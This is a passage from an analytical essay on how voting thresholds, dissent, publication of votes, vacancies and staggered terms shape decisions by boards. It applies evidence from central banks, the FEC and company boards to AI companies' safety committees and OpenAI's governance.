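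Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, using groups of nine that decided by simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity. Only some groups could exchange typed messages before voting. The experimenters also varied the payments so that members' interests aligned in some groups and conflicted in others. Without messages, the three rules produced clearly different results, in the directions the theory predicts. Messages sharply narrowed those differences and improved decisions under every rule. Members mostly told the truth about their evidence, even when their interests conflicted.

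The threshold may therefore matter less than the table of five thresholds suggests if an AI board's members talk openly. But the students each had only one simple fact to report and no reason to protect a colleague or a share price, whereas a director who knows that a test went badly may describe it as inconclusive. The voting rule can also affect how frankly people speak. In the theoretical model in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006), members who are unsure of one another's biases share more information under majority rule than under unanimity. If that holds for AI boards, giving every director a veto could make the discussion less informative.

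### How a supermajority preserves existing policy

When a board votes repeatedly, each vote starts from the results of earlier ones. At every meeting of a central-bank committee, for example, the old interest rate stays in force unless the members change it. Alessandro Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia used this in *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2010) to infer how such committees actually decide.

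The paper compares several models of how a committee sets a rate. In the simple-majority model, the committee always sets the rate that its middle member prefers. In the consensus model, a change needs a supermajority. Two other models have a powerful chair. In one, the chair decides alone. In the other, the chair proposes a rate that the other members can accept or reject, and the old rate continues if they reject it.

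Suppose a committee's five members prefer interest rates of 2%, 2.25%, 2.5%, 2.75% and 3%, and the current rate is 3.5%. Under simple majority, the committee would cut the rate to 2.5%. If four members had to agree, it would stop at 2.75%, because only three members want to go lower. If the rate had started anywhere between 2.25% and 2.75%, the supermajority rule would have left it unchanged. A committee that needs a supermajority therefore leaves some starting rates unchanged, and when it does act, it stops earlier than it would under simple majority.

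Riboni and Ruge-Murcia fitted the models to the interest-rate decisions of the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, Sweden's Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. The consensus model fitted best for all five, even though the Bank of England, the Riksbank and the Federal Reserve formally decide by simple majority. Their members seem to seek broader agreement than their rules require, so a written voting rule may not show how a board decides in practice. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the pattern of rates, and a bank might also leave its rate unchanged to avoid unsettling markets.

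OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might have a similar habit. If its rules let three of five members halt a release, but the chair prefers not to act without a fourth vote, the table's four-vote row describes the committee better. It would then halt 53% of dangerous models rather than 84%. The same habit would also make a halt harder to lift, unless the committee had a separate rule for lifting one.

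Broad agreement also takes time. If each member is independently right 70% of the time, three members agree on the first vote 37% of the time, five members 17% and nine members 4%. A unanimity rule therefore usually means more discussion, and if time runs out, the default applies.

In *Monetary policy deliberations* (2012), a theoretical paper published by the European Central Bank, Laurent Maurin and Jean-Pierre Vidal extended Condorcet's theorem to committees with limited time to discuss a proposal. They found that majority voting suits large committees, while a committee that requires unanimity should be small. Supermajority rules help when conditions are more uncertain, when the proposal is less likely to be right, or when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

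Decisions on frontier models fit that description. The tests are hard to interpret, the executives who draft the release proposal want to sell the model, and missing a serious hazard is far worse than a delay. Maurin and Vidal's result therefore supports requiring a supermajority to approve a release, but not to halt one, since that would make the worse mistake more likely. Their time limit also matters, because a release date is a deadline that the company sets. If the committee must agree on a halt before that date, management can gain an advantage by sending the test results late.

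### Deadlock at the US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign-finance law, has six seats. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and opening an investigation takes four votes. If the commissioners split three to three on a complaint, no investigation begins. Congress designed it this way after Watergate so that neither party could turn the agency against the other.

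The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six votes to act, which is only a simple majority. It deadlocks because it has an even number of seats and because the law in practice divides them equally between two opposing parties. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who was on one side of many of these splits, reported in *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017) that the share of substantive enforcement votes ending in deadlock rose from about 3% in 2006 to about 30% in 2016. The number of seats and the voting rule were the same in both years, so the rise must have come from the people and their politics.

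Even members without party loyalties would often tie. If six people each vote for action with probability 0.7, independently, they split three against three 19% of the time. Adding a sixth member to a board of five can therefore make it less likely to act. With the probabilities used earlier, a board of five voting by simple majority halts 84% of dangerous models. A board of six halts only 74%, because it needs four votes rather than three. A board of seven, which also needs four, halts 87%.

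The Federal Election Commission's threshold is fixed at four votes, so it becomes stricter when seats are empty. With five commissioners it is four-fifths, and with four it is unanimity. In the spring of 2025 the commission fell to three members and could not open an investigation. A threshold set as a share of the members in office would fall as members left, which would let a body keep working but also let fewer people decide.

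Someone planning a political activity can ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, which protects them from penalties if they follow it in good faith. Issuing one also takes four votes, so a tie leaves the person asking without that protection, whereas a tie on a complaint benefits the accused.

*Democrats' Improbable New F.E.C. Strategy* (Shane Goldmacher, The New York Times, 2021) describes how three Democrats on the Federal Election Commission used its four-vote requirement to get complaints heard when they could not start an investigation. After a tie on whether to investigate, the commission still needed four votes to close the file, and four to defend itself in court if the complainant sued it for failing to act. The Democrats withheld those votes. If nobody defends the commission, a judge can rule against it, and if it still does nothing, the law allows the complainant to sue the alleged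 offender directly.

Members of an AI board who fail to stop a release could try something similar if a later step, such as offering the model to more customers, needs the board's approval. Companies can also avoid ties with an odd number of members or a casting vote like the one Anthropic's chief executive held before the company's public offering. The person with the casting vote decides any tie, so who holds it matters a great deal on safety questions.

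### OpenAI's two-thirds rule for removing the chief executive

The only known supermajority rule for votes by OpenAI's directors covers dismissing the chief executive. It came to light in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the bylaws OpenAI's business adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to agree to a dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The chief executive stays unless enough directors vote to dismiss him, so the higher threshold favors Altman.

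How much the two-thirds rule favors Altman depends on the number of directors, and at first it barely changed his position. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the boards as they stood after the restructuring, lists six non-employees on the board of the business: Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Two-thirds of six is four, the same as a simple majority, so three directors could save Altman by refusing to vote against him. Under the old rule, dismissal would have taken five votes on a nonprofit board of eight, so he would also have needed three allies if he voted for himself.

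OpenAI enlarged both boards on July 21, 2026 (date from Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, would join them. That September, Altman was still the only director who was an employee or manager, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who monitor the restructuring. Christiano and Kolter attend the business board's meetings only as observers. If nobody has left, that board now has nine voting directors, eight of them non-employees.

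| Rule | Directors who count | Votes to dismiss | Allies Altman needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of the nonprofit's board, October 2025 | 8, including Altman | 5 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of the business's non-employees, October 2025 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of the business's non-employees, December 2026 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Simple majority of the nonprofit's board, if it still applied in December 2026 | 11, including Altman | 6 | 5 |

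With eight directors, a two-thirds rule requires six votes, or 75%, because two-thirds of eight is more than five. Expanding the board from six directors to eight therefore raised the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from four to six, while three votes could still protect him. If each non-employee director independently favored a justified dismissal with probability 0.7, the chance of reaching the threshold would have fallen from 74% with six directors to 55% with eight. With a simple majority rule, the chance with eight directors would be 81%.

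Drecksler gives a different number of allies. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, reportedly said that Altman would need only two directors besides himself to block a decision. That would be correct if the two-thirds rule covered all seven directors who could vote at the time, including Altman, because five would have to agree and any three could block the decision. If only non-employees count, Altman has no vote and needs three allies.

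Drecksler also notes that just over a third of S&P 500 companies had supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organizations see such rules as protecting incumbents. Such counts usually concern shareholder votes on matters such as mergers and bylaws, so they are only loosely comparable to a board's decision about its chief executive.

Leaving employees out of the vote can make a dismissal easier. Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman in November 2023. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was an employee, and the other three were the only non-employees on the board. Under today's rule, those three could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever.

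### The Foundation's way around the threshold

The two-thirds rule applies to the board of the business, but OpenAI says the Foundation can replace that board's directors "at any time". Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, like California's, made this power a condition of the restructuring.

If five of the eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and three refuse, the motion falls one vote short of the required two-thirds. If the Foundation then removes one of the three, the motion passes, because two-thirds of the remaining seven, rounded up, is five. The Foundation could even overcome a four-to-four split by removing two of Altman's supporters, since four of the remaining six is exactly two-thirds.

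Those removals would take six votes on the Foundation's board of 11, if a simple majority decides. In the even split, the four directors who want Altman to go would need both Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote on the board of the business. Both have safety roles, and their votes would then be pivotal in a decision from which the two-thirds rule appears to exclude them. Six Foundation directors could also protect Altman by replacing directors who wanted to dismiss him.

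It is unclear whether six votes are enough. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the removal power but sets no voting threshold. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, the nonprofit's original bylaws, from January 2016, let a majority of its board add or remove its own members. That is a precedent for a simple majority, but it applied to a different board, and the rules may have changed since.

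Directors would also have to vote out colleagues, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the removal power would mean nothing if these directors were loyal mainly to the business. The two-thirds rule adds to this problem because a bare majority that wants a new chief executive can no longer replace him in one vote, and must first remove a fellow director, which is a more hostile step.

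Shareholders can also remove directors of the business, but only by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain notes that they may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. These rules, too, favor sitting directors. If the Foundation votes its 26% of the shares against a removal, investors holding about 90% of the remaining shares must support it. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and keep control of the board, because that control comes from a separate class of stock. Selling would still make its appointees easier to remove, because removal would then need the support of only two-thirds of the other shareholders' shares, rather than about 90%.

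## Why do members who disagree vote with the rest?

Members of small boards often vote for decisions they have just argued against. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Staff taped its meetings, so researchers can compare what members said with how they voted. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, did this for the years 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Members with a vote objected to his proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents, meaning recorded votes against the decision. (The article first put the objections at 28%, an error that Meade later corrected.)

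More than a third of the objections therefore disappeared before the vote. With the probabilities used earlier, an AI safety committee of five halts 84% of dangerous models by simple majority. If each member who favors a halt likewise gave way 36% of the time, the committee would halt only 40%. This estimate is pessimistic, because members who share a worry may discover this in discussion and hold firm together.

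Members of other bodies also disagree more often than they officially dissent. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth found that US Supreme Court justices of the late 1800s dissented in 40% of their private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions. Meade (2002) reports in *Central Bank Decisions* that nearly a quarter of committee members at the Bank of England disagreed with the first proposal they heard. They dissented in 16.6% of their votes.

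That is still about twice the Federal Reserve's dissent rate, which averaged 7.8% between 1970 and 2002. The Bank's committee was unanimous at only a third of its meetings, compared with slightly more than half for the Fed's. In December 2025, three of the Fed's 12 voters opposed a quarter-point rate cut. Two wanted no cut, and one wanted a larger one. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026), a bank's market commentary, predicted a lasting rise from the very low dissent rates of the past 30 years. It said the size of the rise would depend on who was chosen as the next chair and how political the Fed became.

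### When the chair speaks first

At Fed meetings under Chairman Greenspan, members first discussed the economy while he listened. He then recommended an interest rate, and the others responded. He also voted first. Members who disagreed had to oppose the chairman's proposal in front of him, and according to Fed lore, he would have had to resign if six of the 12 voters had done so.

Even a member who feels no pressure may have good reason to follow a chair who knows more. Suppose a committee of five is judging whether a model is dangerous, and dangerous and safe models are equally common. The chair is right 80% of the time and the other four members 70%. The chair speaks first and calls the model dangerous. For a member whose own evidence points to safety, the odds that the chair is right are

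(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1.

That member does best to agree with the chair. The next speaker faces the same odds, because a colleague who would have agreed with the chair anyway has revealed nothing about their own evidence. If all four members reason like this, the committee is right 80% of the time, as often as its chair. If all five had voted on their own evidence, the majority would have been right 86% of the time.

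OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could easily fall into this pattern. Its chair, Kolter, and another member, Christiano, are AI researchers, while the other three members OpenAI has named come from business, law and the military. Those three would be sensible to give the researchers' views extra weight, but if they did so before saying what they had noticed themselves, the committee would lose that information.

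A chair's effect on decisions is hard to measure. The Fed adopted Greenspan's proposed interest rate at all 40 of the meetings that Meade studied from 1992 to 1996. That could mean he dominated the committee, or that he listened to the first round and proposed what most members already wanted. Henry Chappell, Rob Roy McGregor and Todd Vermilyea studied the chair's power under Greenspan and an earlier chairman, Arthur Burns. For the Greenspan years, they too found far more disagreement in discussion than in the votes, as Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) note in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*.

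The Bank of England reversed the order. When Meade described its meetings in 2002, a deputy governor spoke first and made a proposal, the governor spoke last, and everyone voted simultaneously. Members therefore couldn't see the governor's vote before casting their own, though the governor could hear where the majority stood before voting. This procedure may help explain why the Bank's members dissented more. But the Bank also held members individually accountable for meeting its inflation target, which would encourage dissent whatever the speaking order.

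Members who work for the institution may find dissent harder than outsiders do. Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that outside appointees to the Bank of England's committee dissented more often than the Bank's own officials. The Fed has a similar divide between the governors, who work with the chair in Washington, and the presidents of the 12 regional banks, most of whom attend without a vote in any given year. When Alan Greenspan was chair, non-voters objected to his interest-rate proposals 19.3% of the time and voters 11.8%. People may speak more freely when they won't have to vote. But the non-voters were all regional presidents, while the voters included the governors, so the two groups may have held different views.

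### Protecting a reputation for expertise

Board members also have careers outside the board. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reviews theory about people whose future jobs or standing depend on how skilled outsiders think they are. One early result, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, was that people unsure of their own ability tend to copy one another to avoid being the only one who is wrong.

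Disagreement can damage a member's reputation even if nobody ever learns who was right. Suppose half of all board members are experts who always judge correctly whether a model is dangerous, and the other half are right 60% of the time. Outsiders can't tell which members are experts and never find out whether the model was dangerous. They see only whether two members agree.

Suppose each of two members has a 50% chance of being an expert, experts are always right, and non-experts are right 60% of the time. Each member is then right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and if their judgments are independent, the two agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Outsiders who see them agree should put the chance that a particular member is an expert at (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.68, or 59%. If they see disagreement, the chance is only (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.32, or 31%. Open disagreement makes both members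 look less likely to be experts, including the one who is right, so both gain by settling on a single position beforehand.

Bauke Visser and Otto Swank built a model of committees on this logic. Its members do not know how skilled they are, and their incentive to conform grows as outsiders can see more of their discussions. Gilat Levy reached nearly the opposite conclusion for members who do know how skilled they are. A member who knows their information is poor may take a surprising position to seem clever, and publicity makes this more tempting. Levy also showed that concern for reputation can distort votes even when the committee keeps them secret.

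Both kinds of member could sit on an AI board. A former general has little basis for judging their own skill at reading the results of a biological weapons test, and might conform. An AI researcher who has spent years on such tests might exaggerate a disagreement. Someone trying to learn from the votes would have to allow for both conformity and exaggeration.

### Presenting a united front

A member may also hide a disagreement to protect the institution. Meade suggests several such reasons why Fed members who disagree may still vote with the majority. They may believe that frequent dissent weakens the Fed, or that they owe the chair their support because the chair must defend the decision before Congress. They may also speak up to influence the next decision while accepting that they have lost this one. Blinder and his co-authors described a Fed tradition under which members should dissent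 only if they find the majority's position unacceptable, not merely second best.

Such a member dissents only when the disagreement is large enough. If the chair proposes 5% and the member would prefer 5.25%, the difference is too small to justify a public dissent. This fits the earlier evidence that central banks behave as if they needed more votes than their rules require. Until 1999, the Fed voted on both the interest rate and a "bias", which indicated whether the next change was more likely to be up or down. Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock concluded that the bias helped to build consensus, because a member who wanted a higher rate could accept the current one in exchange for a hint that it would soon rise.

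A vote on halting a model leaves less room for compromise, because the company either releases it or doesn't. A committee could still offer a worried member a partial concession, such as releasing the model to a few customers and voting again after a month. That works well if the member merely wanted more evidence, but poorly if the danger is that someone steals the model in the first week.

If a halt passes by three votes to two, executives can say that even the safety committee was divided, so the two members who oppose it may vote for it to strengthen the committee's position. The recorded five-to-zero vote would then make the halt look more secure than it was. Someone reading the record would assume that three members had to change their minds before a majority could lift the halt, when one would be enough.

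Members who hide their disagreement also withhold information their colleagues could use. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), an article about research on Fed transcripts, reports that members who seemed to differ in how much inflation they would tolerate often disagreed over a factual question, namely how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. Similarly, an AI committee member who seems too cautious may believe that a particular safeguard will fail, and colleagues could check this if the member told them.

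### What happened when the Fed published its debates

In 1993 Greenspan warned Congress that if the Fed published its discussions, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Fed staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, Greenspan revealed that the archives held transcripts of all these meetings. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish new ones after a five-year delay.

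Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had long believed that nobody outside would read what they said in meetings, but then learned that everyone could. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this change to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. In 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, they found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, after the change. Official dissents also fell, from 8.9% of votes between August 1987 and the end of 1993 to 3.6% between 1994 and 2002.

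Comparing the years before and after can't show that publication caused the whole decline. Members may have had less to argue about in the later years. Greenspan had also been in office longer, and an earlier study by George Krause found that dissent tends to fall during a chair's tenure, which Krause attributed to the growing number of officials appointed in that time.

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy and chairman, but newer members have more to prove, so concern for reputation should affect them more. The researchers used software to sort the transcripts by topic and analyzed discussion of the economy separately from discussion of interest rates.

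In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics after the change than experienced members did. In the less scripted discussion of interest rates, newer members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language expressing disagreement. Publicity seems to have made them both better prepared and more conformist.

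To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues, especially Greenspan, talked about later. Newer members became more influential after the change, and the researchers conclude that the gain was at least as important as the loss. But influence over topics is an indirect measure, since a member can steer a discussion toward the wrong subject.

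Iaryczower and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of voting to Fed deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy with and without publicity. Publicity reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall. This was mainly because members who leaned toward high or low interest rates suppressed that leaning to look competent and unbiased. On this account, some of the lost dissent had reflected members' biases rather than useful information.

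Publicity led to better recommendations in recessions and worse ones in booms, with an overall improvement if both kinds of error count equally. An AI board has reason to worry more about missed hazards than false alarms, so publicity that made it more accurate on average could still do harm if the extra mistakes were missed hazards. We can't tell from the Fed's experience which kind of error would become more common on an AI board.

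### Company boards that almost never say no

Dissent is even rarer on company boards. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on a year of complete minutes from each of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes record who said what at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, which dealt with 2,459 decisions and updates.

These boards rejected all or part of what the chief executive wanted in only 2.5% of votes, and in 1% of votes on business matters, as opposed to questions such as staff pay. Votes were not unanimous in 3.3% of cases. The minutes often show directors disagreeing in discussion and the minority then voting with the majority. In 99% of cases management offered only one option, so a director who disliked it had no alternative to support.

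Two of the boards wanted deep cuts in the annual budget that their chief executive had proposed. One demanded a new budget. The other approved the budget unchanged after its chief executive said that interfering with it came close to a vote of no confidence. An AI company's chief executive could say the same about halting a model. Directors who wanted only to delay that model would then have to choose between letting it go ahead and losing the chief executive.

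These boards may have been useful even though opposition was rare. In 63% of meetings they rejected a proposal, asked for more information or took an initiative of their own. A sensible chief executive also avoids proposing what the board will refuse. Boards applied some of the most important pressure without a vote. Four of the companies had replaced their chief executive or were doing so, and at least two of those departures were forced in a way outsiders could not have detected. In one, directors privately told the chief executive that he was no longer wanted, and the company later thanked him for his contribution.

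Larger boards were more openly divided. Each extra director at a meeting raised the likelihood of a split vote by 28% and of disagreement with the chief executive by 20%. But most of these boards belonged to state-owned companies whose directors earned $185 to $350 a meeting, and the minutes did not cover conversations outside meetings.

### What happened to Chinese directors who dissented

China has rare data on how dissent affects a director's career, because in 2004 its stock-market regulator ordered listed companies to disclose how their independent directors voted. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, covers all 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Dissent occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings, and only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented. In more than two-thirds of the cases,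 the dissenter acted alone.

The researchers compared directors who voted on the same proposal. Those with more press coverage or more seats on other boards dissented more. Younger directors also dissented more, but only among those who already had a strong reputation. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, perhaps because they best understood the legal risk. People who ran other companies were the least likely, and directors with social ties to the company's leaders also dissented less. Directors in their first term, who could still hope for a second, dissented less than those in their last.

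This pattern is a concern for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards include the heads of Nubank, BNY and Novartis. Directors like these bring experience of large organizations, but in the Chinese data, people in their position were the slowest to oppose management.

Directors who dissented were reappointed 44.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for colleagues who had not dissented, and 10.7% of them left before their term ended, compared with 7.1%. Those early departures were concentrated among younger and less well-known directors. Over the next three years, however, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues from the same board.

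Dissent also gave some legal protection. When regulators punished a company, they penalized about 44% of its independent directors in some way, but dissenting cut a director's risk to about 31%, other things being equal. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a later study of Chinese voting, found that directors opposed management more often after seeing a director in their network punished for negligence, which suggests that they respond to this risk.

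Although 92% of the proposals passed despite the dissent, outsiders took the dissenting votes as a warning. News coverage of the companies rose sharply, their share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% relative to the market, banks lent them less, and regulators almost always investigated. A lone dissent on an AI board might have similar effects if outsiders could see it.

### Should an AI safety committee publish its votes?

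Outsiders currently cannot see how OpenAI's committee votes. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, but he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has delayed several models or approved every one.

Publication would let people tell the difference and would also reward members for preparing. Maier cites an experiment in which relay swimmers swam faster when the organizers announced each person's time. In another, by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks, people contributed more to a shared fund when others could see who had given what, and less when others saw only anonymous amounts. If the same applies to committees, publishing a tally such as "four to one" without names would do little to encourage effort.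 Publishing names would also let a dissenter build the kind of reputation that helped directors in China.

One argument against publishing each member's vote is that it would expose members to pressure. If a halt passed by three votes to two, executives, investors and foreign governments would know exactly whose mind they needed to change. Secret ballots protect voters from bribes and threats partly by hiding this information. A member who expects angry calls may decide not to cast the third vote for a halt. The committee might also hold its real discussion in an informal meeting beforehand and then follow an agreed script on the record. Publishing some of its reasons would be dangerous, since an explanation of how a model helps to make a pathogen could help someone make it. And because Anthropic now has publicly traded shares, its directors would know that an open dissent could lower the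 share price.

The Fed studies tested the effect of publishing debates, so they don't show that boards should keep votes secret. The Fed already published its members' votes before 1993, when it began to publish their debates too. The Bank of England published each member's vote soon after the meeting and still had twice the Fed's dissent rate. These cases show that members can dissent regularly when the public knows how they voted, but not that publishing votes encourages dissent. The evidence that publication makes members conform is stronger for word-for-word records of discussion than for votes.

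An AI safety committee could therefore publish each member's vote with a short reason and keep the discussion private. Deciding when to publish is harder. The Fed releases its transcripts after five years, but by then an AI model would be obsolete and most of the people responsible might have left. Publishing immediately would expose members while a halt was still in force. A delay of several months would be a reasonable compromise, especially if a regulator such as California's attorney general received the full record immediately. If even that is too much for OpenAI, it could publish an annual count of the releases the committee delayed, to show whether the committee uses its power without naming anyone.

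## What do terms, vacancies and removals do to a majority?

If a board of five votes three to two to halt a model, replacing one of the three with an opponent of the halt reverses the majority. If a board of nine votes six to three, one replacement leaves a majority of five to four, so it takes two to reverse the result. The margin matters more here than the number of seats. One replacement can reverse a five-to-four vote on a board of nine, but it takes two to reverse a four-to-one vote on a board of five.

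Members also leave for ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a conflict of interest. Suppose one member of the board of five leaves, each is equally likely to go, and whoever appoints the successor picks an opponent of the halt. The majority then reverses 60% of the time, because three of the five members support the halt. If two members leave the board of nine, about the same rate of turnover, the majority reverses only if both were supporters, which happens 42% of the time. If successors are equally likely to support or oppose the halt, the figures fall to 30% and 10%.

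If instead one of the three supporters leaves the board of five and is not replaced, the remaining members split two to two. Two votes are too few to impose a halt or to lift one. An existing halt would therefore stay in force, and its opponents would want to fill the seat quickly.

### How empty seats change the odds

Now suppose the board has not yet voted, and a halt takes three votes. If each member votes to halt a dangerous model with probability 0.7, as before, a full board of five halts 84% of dangerous models. That falls to 65% with one seat empty and to 34% with two empty, because all three remaining members must then agree. The board could instead require a majority of the members in office, so that the threshold falls as people leave.

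| Members in office | Dangerous models halted, three votes needed | Safe models halted, three votes needed | Dangerous models halted, majority of those in office | Safe models halted, majority of those in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 6% | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.8% | 78% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 4% |

The first vacancy on a five-member board is equally harmful whether the rule requires three votes or a majority of the remaining members, since a majority of four is also three. After the second vacancy, the majority rule catches more than twice as many dangerous models as the three-vote rule but raises more false alarms. It also lets fewer people decide, as on OpenAI's board, which had shrunk to six members by November 2023.

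Who gains from an empty seat depends on whether the company can release a model by default. If the company needs three members' approval before it can release a model, one vacancy cuts the share of dangerous models released from 16% to 8%, and the share of safe ones from 94% to 82%. Executives who want to sell the model would press for a quick appointment. If the company can release a model unless three members object, the same executives can leave the seat empty.

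### Long terms and gradual change

Staggered terms end in different years, so only some seats can change hands at one time. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and Vandenbussche notes that one term expires in January of every even-numbered year. A president who serves eight years and fills only the seats that open on this schedule makes the fourth appointment, which produces a majority, a year before leaving office. In practice, few governors stay for 14 years, so presidents usually appoint a majority sooner.

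*Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* (2000), a theoretical paper by the economist Christopher Waller, models appointments to a policy board. Two parties want different policies, and the party that wins an election fills vacant seats. Each election changes only a few seats because terms are long and staggered, and each appointment shifts the balance less on a larger board. Policy therefore moves gradually when a new party takes power, whereas a single official appointed by the winner would change it at once.

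Replacing one director can shift a small board's decision more than a large board's. Suppose three directors want to test a new model for one, four and seven months respectively, and the board adopts the middle figure of four. If a newcomer who wants one month replaces the director who wants seven, the middle figure drops to one. On a board of seven whose members want one, two, three and so on up to seven months, the same replacement lowers it only from four to three.

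This smoothing works less well for a decision with only two outcomes. If the board of seven must choose between releasing a model now and holding it for at least four months, the members who want to hold it start with a four-to-three majority. The replacement that shortened testing by one month would reverse this vote. Extra seats help here only if they widen the margin.

An AI board also needs protection from a change of majority for less time than a central bank does. With evenly staggered terms, replacing a majority takes slightly more than half a term, whatever the size of the board. With three-year terms, that would be about two years, during which leading AI companies release several models. Three-year terms could therefore protect a halt for as long as most halts would matter, if members serve full terms.

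### Members who change with experience

A majority can also change when no member leaves. In *First Impressions Matter* (2016), Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon examined how members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee vote as they gain experience. The public can't directly observe how much new members dislike inflation, so new members have a reason to vote for higher interest rates than they otherwise would, to persuade people that inflation will stay low. Once they have a reputation for being tough on inflation, they can vote for lower rates.

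Hansen and McMahon's model predicts that all members become less tough over time, and that those who care more about economic output change the most. The Bank's voting records fit both predictions. They conclude that the early toughness improves policy, and they recommend regular turnover and publication of individual votes, because new members whose votes are public have the strongest reason to show they are tough.

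Their advice conflicts with the case for long terms. Newcomers may be more vigilant, but experienced members are harder to replace and know the institution better. It is also unclear which way an AI board's newcomers would lean. A director with a background in safety research might vote for a halt early on to show independence from the company, then soften after two years of working with its executives. A director from business might start by showing a willingness to cooperate, then become stricter after seeing a bad test result.

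If members soften over time, a three-to-two majority for a halt could disappear even if no one leaves. The risk is greatest when members all joined at once and soften together, as the four members OpenAI named to its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024 might. Staggered appointments would keep a mix of newcomers and experienced members on a committee.

### Directors who block an option they like

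Directors who expect to serve together for years also have a reason not to compromise, according to another theoretical paper, Jason Donaldson, Nadya Malenko and Giorgia Piacentino's *Deadlock on the Board* (2020). A director may reject an improvement because it would become the starting point for later bargaining and make a better option harder to get.

Suppose a board has two camps, and each can block any change. Both want to replace the current chief executive, whom they value at 0 a year. The first camp values an engineer at 4 a year and a lawyer at 1. The second values the lawyer at 4 and the engineer at 1. Only the engineer is available this year.

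If the second camp accepts the engineer, it gets 1 this year and 1 next year, because the first camp will refuse to replace the engineer with the lawyer. That makes 2 in total. If the second camp refuses, it gets nothing this year. But next year both candidates will be available, and the first camp would rather accept the lawyer than keep the current chief executive. If each candidate then has an even chance, the second camp can expect

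0 + (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 2.5.

The second camp therefore refuses the engineer, and the company keeps a chief executive whom every director wants to replace. If that camp's directors were leaving at the end of this year, they would accept the engineer, because accepting would be worth 1 to them and refusing would be worth 0.

Donaldson and colleagues point out that a chief executive can exploit this by favoring directors who disagree with one another, even some who oppose the chief executive. They also find that a more diverse board can be more prone to deadlock, a drawback to weigh against the benefit of a specialist who notices what others miss.

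A halt could last longer for the same reason. Suppose a committee has stopped a model, and every member would accept its release with some extra safeguard. Half want tighter limits on who can use the model, and half want closer monitoring of how people use it. Each half might block the other's proposal to keep its own under consideration. The model would then stay off the market for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous it is. A five-member committee that decides by simple majority is less likely to deadlock this way, since one camp must be larger, but a vacancy can split it evenly.

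### Evidence from staggered company boards

Many ordinary companies have divided their directors into three groups and elected one group a year. A hostile buyer must then win two annual elections to gain a majority of the board, which usually takes more than a year. KSL reports that major US companies have mostly abandoned this practice this century and now elect all directors annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

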